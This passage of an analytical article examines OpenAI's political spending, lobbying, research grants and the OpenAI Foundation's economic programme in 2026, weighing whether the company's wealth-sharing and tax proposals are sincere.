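The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Distances Itself From Cofounder’s Political Donations*. Trump had lowered taxes on capital by signing the 2025 law that enlarged companies' deductions for investment. Brockman may have had reasons for the gift unrelated to taxes, such as AI policy or access to the White House, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders were all working to raise taxes on capital.

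### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who ran for Congress in Manhattan. He wrote the RAISE Act, New York's law on AI safety and transparency. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, liked the blueprint's proposals for audits and incident reports. But he complained to Goldman that the super PAC was attacking a politician who supported "the very policies OpenAI is now endorsing".

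Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that groups favouring stricter AI rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million supporting him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, gives a lower total for the race, $21.3 million, probably because it counts only the two largest networks.

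Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Observers had expected Lasher to win, and Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, had contributed $10 million to help him, so the result doesn't prove that the attacks worked. Lasher promised to pursue similar AI rules and told both sides of the industry, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

The campaign may still have affected other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal that anyone who leads a push for regulation without the industry will become a target. A legislator considering a tax on AI companies could draw the same lesson, even though Bores's law was about safety.

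The industry became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races, and people who follow the industry told him that the companies had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, and its network reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises his analysis. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

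### OpenAI's lobbying

OpenAI also lobbies in its own name, and spent a company record of $1 million on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Issue One, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter, compared with $1.97 million for Anthropic and nearly $6 million for Meta. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier (POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*).

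These totals can't show whether OpenAI has lobbied for its tax ideas. American companies have to disclose which issues and bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took or how much they spent on each.

OpenAI's public positions on AI safety have changed since April. It had supported an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from liability. Transformer reports that after employees objected, OpenAI dropped that bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. OpenAI suggested that SB 315, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could become the basis for federal rules. Leading the Future, which had spent millions against the RAISE Act's author, later endorsed the act. The change is real and counts against Leicht's charge of nihilism. It also shows that OpenAI can support a specific bill when it wants to.

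OpenAI has been much vaguer about taxing and sharing wealth. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman rejected Sanders's proposed 50% stake but offered to help him promote the general idea of public ownership. OpenAI's blueprint had called for exploring taxes on automated labour. But when the company announced research grants on the future of taxes and jobs in August, eleven days after Casar introduced his token tax bill, it did not mention the bill.

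An effective campaign for such taxes would be expensive. Opponents of California's Proposition 40, a proposed one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth, put more than $120 million into fighting it, according to The Next Web's *Tech billionaires pour $120M into killing California’s wealth tax*. Google co-founder Sergey Brin supplied $82 million of that. The union supporting the tax raised $31 million with its allies. A company that wanted Congress to tax capital more heavily would face at least as much opposition.

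### The research grants

OpenAI kept its promise to pay for outside research. It received more than 400 responses to its call for proposals and chose 14 projects in August. The projects share $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, and up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models. The credits cost OpenAI less than their face value if it has spare computing capacity, and they encourage researchers to use its products.

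Half of the projects bear on the economic measures in the blueprint.

| Recipient | What it will do |
|---|---|
| American Enterprise Institute | Connect signs of disruption by AI to policy options, with the Urban Institute |
| Centre for European Policy Studies | Study how workers, firms and countries in Europe share the gains from AI |
| European Centre for International Political Economy | Compare social wealth funds with employee ownership and other ways to spread ownership |
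| Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | Simulate how households would respond to government payments |
| Progressive Policy Institute | Design benefits that follow the worker, and insurance for people whose occupation declines |
| Tax Foundation | Assess ways to tax an economy in which AI changes the balance between wages and profits |
| Windfall Trust | Run working groups on taxes, jobs and welfare in several countries |

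The Abundance Institute will study electricity supply in US states. Two Brazilian institutions will work on mathematics research and hospital records. Yonsei University in South Korea will study how well the country's parliament oversees the government. The Institute for Security and Technology, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Council on Strategic Risks will work on AI safety and national security.

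The organisations OpenAI chose include critics. Two Tax Foundation experts have argued that Altman is wrong about taxes, and Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute criticised the safety-net proposals in Nicastro's article. This is some evidence that OpenAI wants a debate. But it now pays several of the organisations that would normally judge its ideas, and they may be less willing to criticise a company that could fund them again. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027.

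OpenAI also promised to hold discussions at the OpenAI Workshop, a venue it planned to open in Washington in May (OpenAI). The venue would be as useful for meeting legislators whose bills affect the company as for debating the blueprint.

### The Foundation's $250 million

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, has committed far more. Its economic programme starts with $250 million for grants, partnerships and its own projects. The first part will improve data on how AI affects jobs and income, including who receives the gains. The second will support workers through the change, for example with better access to unemployment insurance. The third will look for lasting ways to share wealth if much less of the country's income comes from wages.

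The third part covers the blueprint's most controversial ideas. The OpenAI Foundation says that moving taxes from labour to capital, taxing windfall profits and creating public wealth funds are "serious proposals worth studying". It also suggests that tax rates or dividends could adjust automatically if labour's share falls or profits become unusually large. It wants to work out who would pay for each scheme, who would run it and how to tell whether it worked. OpenAI left most of these questions open in April.

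The sum is ten times what the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future and is the best evidence that people at OpenAI take the subject seriously. But the Foundation can't pass a tax, and as a charity it is barred from supporting candidates and can do only limited lobbying. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so its wealth depends on the success of the company whose profits and shares it may recommend taxing. Independent researchers could reduce this conflict if they were free to publish results the Foundation disliked.

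### Who would pay, and when

OpenAI would owe little under the taxes it names most clearly. A higher corporate tax would cost it nothing while it is losing money, and would fall first on profitable rivals such as Google and Microsoft. A tax like Casar's, of 3% on sales, would cost OpenAI about $1.2 billion a year if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI was also firmer about taxing profits than about taxing automated labour. That preference suits the company, but there are good economic reasons for it, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI was protecting itself.

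OpenAI's investors and employees would pay more if capital gains taxes rose, especially after a stock market listing makes their shares easy to sell. At the rate Khosla proposes, an early investor with a $10 million gain would owe $4.08 million instead of $2.38 million. Khosla is an early investor, so he would have to pay this tax himself. But investors who sold before Congress raised the rate would pay today's rate.

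OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026), but has since postponed any listing until 2027. Investors will want to know whether governments might restrict data centres, delay new models or impose new taxes. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters said the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. A promise to share the wealth could make such restrictions and taxes less likely and OpenAI's shares more valuable.

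OpenAI's existing shareholders could give shares to the public without losing money overall. If the company is worth $1.25 trillion and gives the public 5%, they lose $62.5 billion. They would recover all of it if the gift raised the company's total value by about 5.3%, to $1.316 trillion. This could happen, for example, if the government treated OpenAI more favourably in response. But if that treatment included weaker safety rules or less competition, the public could lose more than its shares were worth.

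The gift would also be easier to arrange before the listing. OpenAI now has to persuade only a limited number of investors. Once anyone can buy the shares, pension funds and small savers will own some of them and could object to a large, unexpected transfer. OpenAI could avoid that dispute by disclosing a public stake in its prospectus, so that buyers would account for it in the price. It would then have to state the size of the stake, who would hold it and what the company expected in return.
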